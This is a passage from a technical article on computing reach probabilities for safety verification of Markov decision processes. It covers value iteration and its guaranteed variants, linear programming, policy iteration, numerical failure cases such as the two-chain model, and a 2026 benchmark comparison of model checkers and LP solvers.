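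In Melekopoglou and Condon's example, by contrast, policy iteration is slow when it changes one state at a time. Littman and colleagues point out that this version stays exponential on the example at any discount factor, while full policy iteration is polynomial once the discount factor is fixed. All these constructions are bad cases for particular update rules. Computing β does not itself require exponential time, because the LP can be solved in polynomial time.

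### Value iteration and the effect of discounting

Value iteration computes the sequence βₖ from the previous section, one term per sweep over the model. A sweep takes time proportional to the number of transitions, so the total running time depends on the number of sweeps.

For the delivery robot, the gap between βₖ and 0.05 is multiplied by 0.4 every two sweeps, because an errand has probability 0.4 of still being undecided after another trip. Convergence can be far slower, even for a small model. Hartmanns and colleagues describe an older example with two chains of n states, one ending in a target state and the other in a harmless one. The system enters each chain with probability 1/2. At each later step it moves forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the start.

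By symmetry, the reach probability from the start is 1/2, but value iteration's estimate stays at 0 until sweep n, when it rises only to 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 20, the model has 41 states, and a run takes about 1.6 million steps on average to reach the end of a chain. Value iteration takes several million sweeps to get from 0 to 0.49. The linear program for the same model has 39 variables.

Discounting removes this problem. With a discount factor γ below 1, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ in any model. If the initial error is at most 1, reducing it to one in a million takes at most 132 sweeps for γ = 0.9, 1,375 for γ = 0.99 and 13,809 for γ = 0.999, regardless of the number of states. This bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so it is infinite for reach probabilities, where γ is 1.

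Feinberg and He (2020), in *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies*, prove a strongly polynomial bound for discounted problems when the discount factor, the size of the rewards and the desired precision are fixed. The bound does not extend to finding an exactly optimal policy. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013) gives an example where the number of iterations this takes grows exponentially with the number of actions. The rewards in the example stay bounded, but some actions are so close in value that only a very accurate estimate can distinguish them.

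Discounting would make value iteration converge faster on a reach problem, but it would change the answer, as it does for the delivery robot's falls. In the two-chain example with n = 20 and γ = 0.99, value iteration converges quickly, but to a value below 0.0001 instead of 0.5.

Deadlines can make the problem harder. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proves that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether a policy that maximises the probability of reaching a target within H steps should begin with a given action. This means that the problem is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Without the deadline, the LP solves the corresponding problem in polynomial time.

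The difficulty arises because a large deadline H can be written in few digits. Thirty binary digits are enough for a deadline of a billion steps, and value iteration then needs a billion sweeps. The numbers it computes can also become exponentially long, because a probability that halves at every step gains a binary digit each time. When the deadline is at most polynomial in the size of the model, value iteration computes the answer in polynomial time.

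### How a short description produces many states

All these bounds take the list of states as given. Engineers usually describe a system by its variables and the rules for how they change, and software produces the list from that description. A system with n variables that each take k values has up to kⁿ states.

| What the description contains | Number of states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n variables with k values each | up to kⁿ | 10 variables with 10 values: 10 billion |
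| A board with m placements of the characters, and c coins | up to m·2ᶜ | 3,600 placements and 20 coins: 3.8 billion |
| d continuous quantities, each cut into k intervals | kᵈ | 6 quantities with 100 intervals: 1 trillion |
| A model with N states and r rules, each with a q-state automaton | up to N·qʳ | 10 rules with 3 automaton states: 59,049·N |

Storing one eight-byte number for each of a trillion states takes eight terabytes, not counting the transitions. Each added two-valued variable doubles the number of states, so an algorithm whose running time is the cube of that number takes eight times as long. A bound that is polynomial in the number of states is therefore exponential in the number of variables.

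The second row is a simplified version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects coins in a maze and avoids ghosts. A maze of 60 squares with one ghost has 60 × 60 = 3,600 placements of the two characters. Each coin is either present or eaten, so every coin doubles the number of combinations. The total is an upper limit because some combinations may be impossible. If all 20 coins lie in a row along a dead-end corridor, the player can only eat them in order, so the coins have 21 possible patterns instead of about a million.

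The number of actions can also grow. Baier and colleagues give the example of scheduling jobs on identical processors, where a state is the set of jobs still to be done. Thirty jobs give about a billion states. With two processors, the scheduler can start with any of 435 pairs of jobs, and the LP has an inequality for each pair.

Position, speed and angle are continuous, so a state space made up of them is infinite unless it is divided into cells. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, do this for a robot that must cross a 50 by 50 metre room without hitting a wall. Cells of one square metre and 18 possible directions give 45,000 combinations of cell and direction. They simulate each combination 1,000 times to estimate the transition probabilities, for a total of 45 million moves.

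This is manageable on a laptop, even with a finer grid of 100 by 100 cells. But a full transition matrix for that grid has 100 million entries per action. If the state also included the robot's velocity in each direction, the same resolution on all four axes would give 100 million cells and 10¹⁶ matrix entries per action. Schmid and Lygeros therefore consider storing the full matrix feasible only for systems with few dimensions.

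Rules about the order of events add states through the automaton product. For the warning rule, the automaton has three states, so the paired model is at most three times as large as the original. With several rules, the automaton sizes multiply, so ten separate three-state automata can be in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states. A single complicated rule can add even more. Baier and colleagues explain that translating a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) into a deterministic automaton can cause a double-exponential blow-up, one exponential for building an automaton and another for making it deterministic. No general method avoids double-exponential time, because deciding whether some policy satisfies an LTL formula with probability 1 is complete for that complexity class. The blow-up depends on the length of the formula, so a short rule may add little to a large model.

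### Is there a way around the list of states?

For some systems, a program can work directly on the short description without listing the states, but no method does this efficiently for all systems. Balaji and colleagues outline the usual kind of proof, which shows that a short description can produce a structure large enough to hold the entire memory of an exponential-time computation, so answering questions about the structure is as hard as running the computation.

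Chess on an n × n board gives a concrete version of the argument. The agent plays White, and Black chooses uniformly at random among its legal moves. The unsafe states are the positions in which White is checkmated. If a game ends in any other way, or exceeds a very large fixed number of moves, a new one begins from the same starting position. The rules fit on a few pages, but the number of positions is exponential in the size of the board.

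If White can avoid defeat whatever Black plays, β is 0. If Black can force a win, the random player has a positive probability of finding the winning moves in each game, whatever White does. Over endlessly many games this is certain to happen, so β is 1. Computing β from the rules would therefore decide whether Black can force a win, which is EXPTIME-complete for generalised chess. Because β is either 0 or 1 here, even an estimate with an error of 0.4 would be enough to decide it. So no algorithm that works for every system can compute β, exactly or approximately, in time polynomial in the length of the description.

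Baier and colleagues report that many questions about policies become undecidable if the agent sees only part of the state. No algorithm can correctly answer every instance of an undecidable question, however long it runs.

These theorems cover the worst case over all descriptions, but a particular system may have structure that makes it easy. Suppose 20 delivery robots work in 20 separate buildings and never affect each other. Each robot has four states, so together they have 4²⁰, or about a trillion. The smallest probability that at least one of them falls is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, and computing it takes only the two-variable LP for a single robot. In the Pac-Man example, if eating a coin changes neither the ghost's behaviour nor the player's possible moves, the coins don't affect the risk of being caught. The 3.8 billion states then reduce to 3,600 for the safety question. The hardness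 results don't establish how many real systems have such structure, or how easily a program can find it.

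## Approximation with guaranteed error, and examples on which solvers fail

An LP solver can compute β directly when the list of states fits in memory, but most model checkers use value iteration, which only approximates β. PRISM and Storm do so by default. To compare the result with a threshold, an engineer has to know how large the error can be and whether the estimate is above or below the true value.

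### When to stop value iteration

Each sweep of value iteration replaces every state's estimate. For the delivery robot, the junction's new estimate is the smaller of 0.1 and the ramp's old estimate. The ramp's new estimate is 0.03 plus 0.4 times the junction's old one. If both estimates start at 0, the first four sweeps give the junction 0, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.042, and its later estimates approach 0.05 from below.

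The usual rule is to stop when no estimate changes by more than a chosen tolerance in one sweep. With a tolerance of 0.005, the computation for the robot stops after the fifth sweep, in which the ramp's estimate rises by 0.0048. The junction's estimate is then 0.042, which is 0.008 too low. An engineer with the threshold p = 0.045 would wrongly conclude that some policy meets it.

The stopping rule checks how much the estimates changed in the last sweep, which is a poor measure of the remaining error. If every sweep multiplies the error by r, the remaining error is r/(1 − r) times the last change. For r = 0.5 the two are equal, but for r = 0.99999 the remaining error is about 100,000 times the last change. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives a small MDP in which the maximal probability of reaching a target is 0.75. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, PRISM and Storm both returned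 0.7248, an error more than 25,000 times the tolerance. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ improved the answer to 0.7497. But in general the user doesn't know r, so can't tell how tight the tolerance has to be.

### Inductive upper bounds

Value iteration can also start from 1. The junction's estimates then fall to 0.1, 0.1, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.058. After the fifth sweep, the ramp's estimate is also 0.058. Another update leaves the junction at 0.058 and lowers the ramp to 0.0532. Since neither number rises, the pair (0.058, 0.058) is an inductive upper bound.

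Such a bound is safe to use because some policy has a reach probability no higher than the bound. Let u(s) ≥ 0 be the bound's value at state s, with u = 1 in unsafe states. One update raises none of these values, so every state s has an action for which the average of u over the next states is at most u(s). Suppose the agent always takes such an action, and each run ends when it enters an unsafe state. For runs starting from s, the average of u over the states they are in after n steps is then at most u(s). Every run that has entered an unsafe state contributes 1 to this average and no run contributes less than 0, so the probability of having entered one by step n is at most u(s). This holds for every n, so the policy's reach probability, and therefore β(s), is at most u(s).

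For the robot, the bound (0.058, 0.058) gives the policy "always detour", whose actual reach probability is 0.05. The argument holds for any numbers that pass the test, even guessed ones.

An upper bound that is not inductive may yield no policy. The pair (0.05, 0.09) is at least β in both states, but at the junction the average is 0.1 for the short route and 0.09 for the detour, so neither action keeps it at or below 0.05. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore require an inductive bound for their shield, which must always leave the agent at least one permitted choice.

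### Interval iteration

Haddad and Monmege (2014), in *Reachability in MDPs*, run value iteration from 0 and from 1 in parallel, and stop when the two estimates differ by at most ε in every state. The true value then lies between the two estimates, in an interval no wider than ε.

| Sweep | Junction, from below | Junction, from above | Ramp, from below | Ramp, from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
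| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.042 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.07 | 0.042 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.0468 | 0.058 |
| 6 | 0.0468 | 0.058 | 0.0468 | 0.0532 |

The lower estimate is the deadline value βₖ, which counts every run still undecided after k steps as safe, while the upper estimate counts those runs as falls. For example, the 0.07 in the third sweep comes from a robot that takes the detour first and then the short route, so no run is undecided after three steps.

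A threshold test often needs only one of the two bounds. The fifth sweep shows that some policy meets p = 0.06, and the sixth shows that no policy meets p = 0.045. For p = 0.05, the exact value of β, the iteration never decides, because the upper estimate approaches 0.05 but never reaches it. Tools commonly report the midpoint of the final interval, but the upper end is safer for checking that a threshold is met, because the midpoint may lie below β.

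Interval iteration prevents false answers but can still be slow. On a version of the two-chain model from the previous section, Haddad and Monmege's prototype needed 10,548 sweeps to place the true value of 0.5 between 0.4995 and 0.5005. In Quatmann and Katoen's example, the interval iteration in PRISM and Storm gave correct answers after roughly 300,000 sweeps.

### Why end components keep the interval open

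The two estimates meet only if every run eventually ends. Suppose the robot again has the "wait" action on the ramp, so that β is 0. A robot that waits forever stays undecided, and the iteration from above counts it as fallen. The upper estimate therefore still approaches 0.05, while the lower estimate stays at 0.

For the minimum probability, the graph search that prepares the LP also solves this problem. It sets the values of the safe states to 0, which leaves only one solution, and both estimates converge to it.

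The maximum probability needs a different treatment. If an opponent chooses the robot's actions and wants it to fall, the ramp's new upper estimate is the larger of its old value (for waiting) and 0.03 plus 0.4 times the junction's value (for crossing). This estimate starts at 1 and stays there, although the true maximum is 0.07. Haddad and Monmege show an MDP in which the upper estimate stays at 1 in two states whose true value is 0.5. The common preparatory step of merging states whose maximum probability is exactly 0 or 1 does not help there.

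Their solution is to collapse each end component into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of it. On the ramp, this removes "wait" and leaves "go". The maximum doesn't change, because a run that stays inside forever never reaches an unsafe state. The same step would be a mistake for the minimum, because staying inside is the safest choice. Removing "wait" would raise the minimum from 0 to 0.05.

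### Finding an upper bound sooner

Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration uses the runs that are still undecided to compute an upper bound. Under "always detour", a robot that starts at either the junction or the ramp has fallen with probability 0.03 after two steps and is still undecided with probability 0.4. Let m be the larger of the two states' reach probabilities. The undecided runs are at the junction or the ramp, so m is at most 0.03 + 0.4·m, which gives m ≤ 0.05. The same argument shows that the smaller probability is at least 0.05, so both are exactly 0.05. Two sweeps therefore give the exact value, which interval iteration only approaches.

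Let x(s) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state from state s within k steps, and y(s) the probability of still being undecided after k steps. In a model without choices, every undecided state's reach probability lies between the smallest and largest of the ratios x(s)/(1 − y(s)). On a chain with the same true value as the earlier example, 0.75, only about 0.004% of runs from the initial state end within three steps, but all the ratios are already exactly 0.75.

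Choices make the upper bound harder to justify. When maximising, the algorithm picks the actions that look best if every undecided run is worth the current upper bound. If that bound were smaller, other actions might look better, and the ratios for the chosen actions don't apply to those. In an MDP with a true maximum of 0.5, the largest ratio after two sweeps is only 0.29, which is too low to be an upper bound. Sound value iteration therefore also computes the smallest upper bound at which all its choices would still be optimal, 0.75 in this example, and does not go below it. The minimum works analogously, but sound value iteration needs the same preparation for end components as interval iteration.

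Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, start from the observation that ordinary value iteration usually gives a good answer and only lacks a proof of it. Their method works as follows:

1. Run value iteration from 0 until the usual stopping rule applies.
2. Guess an upper value for each state by adding the permitted error to its estimate.
3. Update the guessed values. If none of them rises, they are an inductive upper bound, and β lies between the estimates and the guess.
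4. If none of them falls and some rise, or if one drops below the lower estimate, discard the guess and return to step 1 with a stricter tolerance.
5. If some rise and others fall, or if the proven interval is still too wide, update both sets of numbers again.

Suppose the robot's estimates have reached 0.042 in both states and the permitted error is 0.005. Adding the error to the estimates gives a guess of 0.047 in both states. An update raises the ramp's value to 0.0488, so the method discards the guess. Two sweeps later, both estimates are 0.0468 and the guess is 0.0518. An update now lowers the ramp's value to 0.0507 and leaves the junction's unchanged, which proves that the guess is an upper bound.

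Hartmanns and Kaminski admit that the method may never finish, because a correct upper bound may not be inductive and may never become inductive. This can happen even in the robot example if all states update at once. The pair (0.051, 0.06) is above β, and its next values are (0.06, 0.0504), (0.0504, 0.054) and (0.054, 0.0502). At every update one number falls and the other rises. The method's usual guesses wouldn't produce this pair, and the implementation also abandons a guess after ten times as many sweeps as it spent on the preceding estimate. *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration* (2023) extends the method to a model of recursive programs and improves the guesses by adding different amounts in different states, in proportions taken from an approximate eigenvector. For the robot near β, adding amounts in the ratio 1 to 0.63 makes both numbers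 fall at every update.

Optimistic value iteration also produces correct reach probabilities without collapsing end components, which saves the memory that the rebuilt model would take. But it can fail to finish in another way, because its guesses may keep climbing towards a false solution. Hartmanns and Kaminski had met no practical model where this happened, but Hartmanns and colleagues later found several benchmarks with end components on which the method finished only after collapsing them. When the method does finish, the proof takes little extra computation. In most of the 2019 tests, it added less than 50% to the running time of ordinary value iteration.

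### Two chains and a misleading jump

In theory, linear programming and policy iteration are exact, so they need no such precautions. Hartmanns and colleagues, whose revised guide appeared in March 2026, tested whether this holds for real programs. They added one action to the two-chain model.

The start is state 0. The positive chain runs from 1 to the unsafe state n, and the negative chain runs from −1 to the harmless state −n. The original steps, which return to the start with probability 1/2, become the action "move". A new action, "jump", leads directly to n or −n with probability 1/2 each.

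Always jumping gives a reach probability of 1/2, the same as always moving. The best policy for avoiding state n is to jump in n − 1, the last state before the unsafe end, and move in every other state. On each attempt from the start, the agent gets as far as n − 1 with probability q and as far as −(n − 1) with the same probability.

- At n − 1 the jump ends the run, unsafely with probability q/2 and safely with probability q/2.
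- At −(n − 1) the move ends the run safely with probability q/2 and otherwise returns to the start for a new attempt.

Every attempt is twice as likely to end safely as unsafely. Since the run eventually ends, the reach probability from the start is 1/3. Moving at n − 1 would be worse than jumping, because it leads to n half the time and otherwise back to the start, where the reach probability is 1/3. That gives 2/3, compared with 1/2 for jumping. In every other state, moving gives less than 1/2. These values satisfy β's equation, and they are the only solution because the model has no end component apart from its two final states. A policy that maximises the reach probability jumps only at −(n − 1) and reaches n with probability 2/3.

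For n = 20, ordinary value iteration returned 0.247 for the minimum and 0.500 for the maximum in both Storm and mcsta, the other model checker in the study. The other methods failed as n grew. The table gives the largest n for which both answers were within 0.01 of the true values.

| Method | Program | Correct up to n = |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | Gurobi, COPT, CPLEX | 18 |
| Policy iteration | Storm | 20 |
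| Linear programming | HiGHS, Mosek | 22 |
| Linear programming | GLPK | 24 |
| Linear programming | Glop | 25 |
| Linear programming | lp_solve | 28 |
| Linear programming | SoPlex | 34 |

Beyond these limits, the programs reported about 1/2 for both the minimum and the maximum, although GLPK and Glop still found the correct minimum for some larger n. These models are tiny by the standards of the field, and the one at n = 19, where Gurobi first gives a wrong result, has 39 states.

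Value iteration's result of 0.247 would lead an engineer to accept a threshold of 0.3 that no policy can meet. The LP solvers' result of 1/2 for the minimum would lead the engineer to reject a threshold of 0.4 that some policy can meet. Their result of 1/2 for the maximum is the most dangerous of these errors, because the engineer would certify an untrusted agent for a threshold of 0.6 when the agent can reach the unsafe state with probability 2/3.

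### Why no fixed tolerance is enough

LP solvers that compute with rounded numbers accept an inequality that fails by less than a set tolerance. In the two-chain model, a tiny violation can cause a large error. If, in the LP for the minimum, the start and the whole positive chain are given the value 1/2, as if the agent always jumped there, then the last state before the safe end of the negative chain can have the value 1/4, the one before it 3/8, and so on. Each state's value is half as far from 1/2 as its successor's, so the first state gets 1/2 − 2⁻ⁿ.

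All the inequalities now hold except the one for moving from the start. It requires the start's value to be at most 1/2 − 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, and the candidate violates it by 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, yet the candidate's value at the start is wrong by 1/6. The error is larger than the violation because the violation counts once for each visit to the start. The dual LP gives the expected number of visits under the best policy as 2ⁿ/3, so the error is 2ⁿ/3 × 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = 1/6.

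With Gurobi's default tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the violation is small enough for the solver to accept from n = 19 on. With HiGHS's default of 10⁻⁷, this happens from n = 23 on. Both values agree with the measured limits. Hartmanns and colleagues repeated the test with other tolerances and found no difference between the two solvers at equal settings. The calculation fits all their results.

| Tolerance | Violation falls below it from n = | Gurobi and HiGHS correct up to n = |
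|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 13 | 12 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 15 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19 | 18 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 23 | 22 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 26 | 25 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 29 | 28 |

Making the tolerance ten times smaller allows three or four more states per chain. No single tolerance works for every model, because the violation is multiplied by the number of visits, which has no upper limit. Gurobi accepts no tolerance below 10⁻⁹, and floating-point arithmetic sets a further limit. Just below 1/2, neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 2⁻⁵⁴ apart, so from n = 54 on the computer cannot distinguish 1/2 − 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ from 1/2. Hartmanns and colleagues note that the guaranteed variants of value iteration also fail to converge for large enough n if they use floating-point numbers. These variants become extremely slow long before that.

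### Policy iteration with an approximate evaluator

Policy iteration chooses its next policy by comparing the values of different actions, so an error in a value can make it miss an improvement. Hartmanns and colleagues prove that the final answer can be off by more than ε even if every policy's values are correct to within ε.

In the counterexample, the task is to compute the maximal probability of reaching a goal. In the initial state, action a reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise fails permanently. Action b reaches the goal with probability δ/2, fails permanently with probability δ/2, and otherwise returns to the initial state. Always choosing b reaches the goal with probability 0.5.

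Policy iteration starts with a, whose value is 0.1. Trying b once before returning to a is worth δ/2 + (1 − δ) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.4·δ. An evaluator with precision ε may return 0.1 + ε for a and the correct value for b. If δ is less than 2.5·ε, a then appears better and the algorithm stops. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 2 × 10⁻⁶, the resulting policy reaches the goal with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, an error 400,000 times as large as ε. If failure is the unsafe event and its probability is being minimized, policy iteration likewise stops at a policy with a risk of 0.9 when 0.5 is possible.

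The algorithm stays correct if it only has to identify the better action and does so with certainty. It can compute an interval for each action's value and refine the intervals until the best action's interval no longer overlaps the others. The intervals of two equally good actions always overlap, so the algorithm also needs a rule for ties.

### Exact arithmetic, certificates and verified solvers

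Computing with fractions avoids rounding. Storm's exact mode solves the two-chain models correctly but takes longer. Fractions help value iteration little, since the robot's estimates gain digits with every trip and still never equal 1/20. Exact modes therefore use other algorithms. Storm combines policy iteration with Gaussian elimination, a direct method for solving linear equations. Rational search takes a rounded estimate such as 0.0499999, tries a simple fraction nearby, here 1/20, and tests whether it satisfies β's equation exactly. If it doesn't, value iteration continues.

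Exact results take considerably longer to compute. In Hartmanns and colleagues' tests, rational search solved 25 of 80 benchmark problems within the time limit, while the most successful guaranteed floating-point methods solved 77. Starting from a good policy can make exact linear programming much faster. Giro reports that an exact simplex solver took less time than value iteration itself when it started from the policy that value iteration had found. SoPlex also runs a floating-point phase before the exact one, but it crashed on the numerically difficult models.

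Checking an answer takes far less work than computing it exactly. An inductive upper bound is a certificate that the recipient can check by writing its numbers as fractions, performing one exact update and confirming that none of them rises. This takes one pass over the model, however many sweeps the solver needed. Like certificates from Farkas' lemma, the bound proves without a graph search that some policy meets a threshold, but it uses one number per state instead of one per action.

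A certificate also protects against programming errors, which no theorem about an algorithm can rule out. mcsta returned some wrong answers even with sound value iteration and interval iteration, and Hartmanns and colleagues suspect bugs in the code that collapses end components. On the two-chain model, however, certificates have to be very precise. Any inductive upper bound below 1/2 must give the states next to the start slightly different values from the start. From n = 54 on, these differences are too small for 64-bit numbers, so the certificate needs longer fractions.

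In formal verification, a solver's developers write a computer-checked proof that the program always returns a correct result. Earlier projects such as *CertRL* formalised the proofs that value iteration and policy iteration converge, but a program that implements a convergent algorithm may still return a wrong result because it rounds numbers. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) extends verification to a program that uses IEEE 754 arithmetic, the standard floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors.

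Interval iteration can tolerate rounding if the program always rounds the lower estimate down and the upper estimate up. The lower estimate then never exceeds β and the upper estimate never falls below it, so rounding can at worst stop the interval from shrinking. On the two-chain model with n = 54 or more, the upper estimate for the minimum can't fall below 1/2 in 64-bit arithmetic, so a correct program would return a wide interval, whereas the LP solvers return a wrong number.

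## What solver benchmarks measure

Worst-case theorems favour linear programming, but every floating-point method fails on the two-chain model once its chains are long enough. An engineer cannot use either result to choose a program for an ordinary model. Most model checkers default to value iteration, and until recently many of them could not use an LP solver at all. Hartmanns and colleagues asked whether the field had concentrated on the wrong family of algorithms. Their comparison appeared in the *International Journal on Software Tools for Technology Transfer* in March 2026 and extends one they presented at a conference in 2023.

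### How the comparison works

The study uses two independently written model checkers, Storm and mcsta, and ten LP solvers, some commercial, such as Gurobi and COPT, and others open-source, such as HiGHS. In the main experiments, each run had four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 15 minutes. The time limit includes building the model, but the reported running times exclude that step because it is the same for every algorithm. An answer counts as wrong if it differs from the true value by more than 0.1% of that value. For the delivery robot, any answer from 0.04995 to 0.05005 would count as correct.

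Most results come from 80 benchmark instances, each a model with fixed parameters and one question about it. The solver must compute a reach probability in 35 instances and an expected reward, such as the expected number of steps to a goal, in the other 45. Fifty instances come from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, which includes realistic case studies. Another 18 are gridworlds, in which an agent moves across a grid, sometimes among moving obstacles. The last 12 come from a collection of models with non-trivial end components.

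To choose the 80, the researchers ran a few algorithms on a larger collection. They kept an instance only if at least one algorithm needed more than five seconds and at least one succeeded in under two minutes. This left 144 instances, which they thinned by hand so that no model dominated. The procedure removes trivial instances, but it also removes those on which every trial algorithm was slow, so the set can't show how often all methods fail.

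The true value is known for only 71 of the 80 instances. The preprint of the article lists 74 correct answers for value iteration in Storm, so at least three of them could not be checked against a known true value.

### Value iteration against ten LP solvers

The preprint gives these counts for ordinary value iteration and for LP solvers at their default settings:

| Method | Model checker | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
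|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Value iteration | mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| LP, Gurobi | Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| LP, Gurobi | mcsta | 45 | 1 | 34 |
| LP, COPT | mcsta | 44 | 1 | 35 |
| LP, HiGHS | mcsta | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| LP, Mosek | mcsta | 32 | 0 | 48 |
| LP, CPLEX | mcsta | 28 | 1 | 51 |
| LP, Glop | mcsta | 19 | 0 | 61 |
| LP, SoPlex | Storm | 11 | 1 | 68 |
| LP, SoPlex with exact fractions | Storm | 10 | 0 | 70 |
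| LP, GLPK | Storm | 7 | 0 | 73 |
| LP, lp_solve | mcsta | 6 | 0 | 74 |
| LP, Z3 with exact fractions | Storm | 1 | 0 | 79 |

The best LP solver left 32 instances unsolved, compared with one for value iteration, but it gave fewer wrong answers than value iteration's five. An engineer can avoid those errors without switching to LP, because optimistic value iteration and interval iteration in Storm each solved 77 instances with no wrong answers. Both were slower than ordinary value iteration, so the guarantee takes some extra time, but it leaves few additional instances unsolved. Exact rational search solved only 25.

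The same guaranteed methods did worse in mcsta, where optimistic value iteration gave 2 wrong answers, interval iteration 12 and sound value iteration 13. Switching from Storm to mcsta also changed running times about as much as switching between guaranteed methods. Quatmann and Katoen, and later Hartmanns and Kaminski, had reported that their new methods clearly beat interval iteration. Hartmanns and colleagues found no clear winner among the three and suggested that the earlier tests may have used inefficient implementations or a different mix of models.

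### How much tuning helps linear programming

The LP solvers in the table ran without most of the available optimisations, two of which help considerably. One is a warm start, in which the model checker runs value iteration for a limited number of sweeps and uses the estimates to narrow the range of each LP variable. The other is to solve the model one component at a time, where a component is a largest possible group of states that can all reach one another. If a robot climbs a ten-storey building and never comes back down, each floor can be a separate component. The model checker then solves ten small LPs instead of one large one, starting with the top floor and using each floor's values as constants when it solves the floor below.

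Both optimisations made LP faster, with few exceptions, and increased the number of instances it solved. In a separate experiment that solved components in order, Gurobi got 60 instances right at its default tolerance and HiGHS got 56, despite a time limit of only ten minutes. Different hardware may explain part of the gain over the 47 and 38 in the table. The guaranteed forms of value iteration solved 77 instances, still well above both LP results.

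More processor cores help less. In one test, Gurobi solved 49 instances with 4 threads and 55 with 16, though its 4-thread count varies between 47 and 49 across experiments. Other tests changed how the LP is written, using tighter bounds on the variables, an objective that covers only the initial state, or equations for states with a single action. Each change made a large difference on some instances, but none was clearly better overall.

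Loosening the solver's tolerance is a poor way to save time on these models. Going from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ reduced Gurobi's time for the whole set from 225 to 209 minutes but raised the number of wrong answers from 0 to 9. The default of 10⁻⁶ took 220 minutes and gave one wrong answer. However, a stricter tolerance does not always give fewer wrong answers. HiGHS gave none at 10⁻⁶ and two at 10⁻⁷.

### Why the method with the best guarantee is slow

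Hartmanns and colleagues conclude that LP almost always performs worse than the other approaches, even with commercial solvers and tuned settings. Littman and colleagues observed something similar in 1995, but LP solvers have improved greatly since then, so the new comparison is a much stronger test.

The measurements are consistent with the theorem, which limits how fast the running time can grow on the worst possible models. The benchmarks measure running time in seconds on 80 particular models, most of which are far from the worst case for value iteration.

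For the earlier model with a million undecided states and 20 million possible transitions, value iteration does about 20 billion multiplications if it needs 1,000 sweeps. An ordinary processor can finish these within minutes. An interior-point method needs far fewer steps, but each step solves a system of linear equations with roughly a million unknowns. The textbook method takes about N³ operations for N unknowns, or 10¹⁸ here. Solvers avoid most of this work because nearly all the coefficients are zero, but how much they avoid depends on the model. Value iteration loses its advantage only when the number of sweeps becomes very large, as it does for the two-chain model.

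Comparing Gurobi's own algorithms is a more direct test, because the polynomial guarantee applies to its barrier method, an interior-point method, but not to its two simplex methods.

| Algorithm in Gurobi | Polynomial guarantee | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | yes | 42 |
| Dual simplex | no | 47 |
| Primal simplex | no | 50 |
| Automatic choice | depends on the choice | 49 |

The algorithm with the guarantee solved the fewest instances, so the guarantee didn't predict which algorithm would do best. The differences were modest, though, and the barrier method and dual simplex took similar times on most instances.

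LP may also be slow because it is general. Littman and colleagues remarked that linear programming doesn't appear to exploit the special structure of MDPs, and they expected algorithms designed for MDPs to do better. Giro shows that the dual simplex method is policy iteration in another form, even without discounting. Any difference in speed between the two must then come from how each program carries out the steps. Policy iteration can change the action in many states at once, and it can use equation solvers suited to Markov chains. A general LP solver works without the information that its inequalities describe an MDP.

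Policy iteration is sensitive to errors in evaluating policies, and several fast equation solvers led to between 3 and 10 wrong answers on the 80 instances. Evaluating policies with exact fractions gave no wrong answers and solved more instances than the same elimination method with rounded numbers. Hartmanns and colleagues suspect that rounding errors cause needless policy changes. Solving components in order raised the number of instances that exact policy iteration solved from 27 to as many as 50, so it is practical for many models when an engineer needs an exact answer.

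### Models on which value iteration loses

The ranking is reversed on one group of 200 realistic MDPs from runtime monitoring, where a program watches a system through noisy sensors and estimates the risk of letting it continue. This risk is a conditional probability because it depends on the sensor readings so far. To compute it, the monitor unrolls the model along a record of 50 to 1,000 observations and sends runs that contradict the record back to the initial state. This turns the conditional probability into an ordinary reachability probability, but most runs may restart many times before they end.

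The same feature makes the two-chain model hard. Ordinary value iteration gave wrong results on many of the 200 models, and methods based on value iteration did clearly worse overall than policy iteration and linear programming.

In the 2023 version of the study, Gurobi finished each of the 200 models in under a second, but 45 of its answers were wrong. Most of the wrong answers were 0, so an operator who relied on them would have seen no risk where there was some. Optimistic value iteration gave no wrong answers but finished on only 116 models. The exact mode of SoPlex failed on 112, mostly because it crashed. Exact policy iteration did better than both exact LP solvers, and for models like these it is the safest of the methods tested.

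It is unclear how common such models are. In 2023 the researchers looked for other collections of MDPs that are hard for value iteration and found none. They also adapted a random generator that had produced difficult two-player games, but the MDPs it produced took only seconds to solve, even with far more states. These results support using value iteration by default, but they are weak evidence about safety models, since a system that retries until it either succeeds or fails badly has the kind of loop that makes an MDP hard for value iteration.

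### Merging equivalent states

A model checker can also try to shrink the model before solving it. Suppose the delivery robot's building has two identical ramps. The robot faces the same probabilities on either ramp, so merging the two states doesn't change the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

Bisimulation is the general form of this idea. It sorts the states into groups that meet two conditions:

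- either all states in a group are unsafe or none is;
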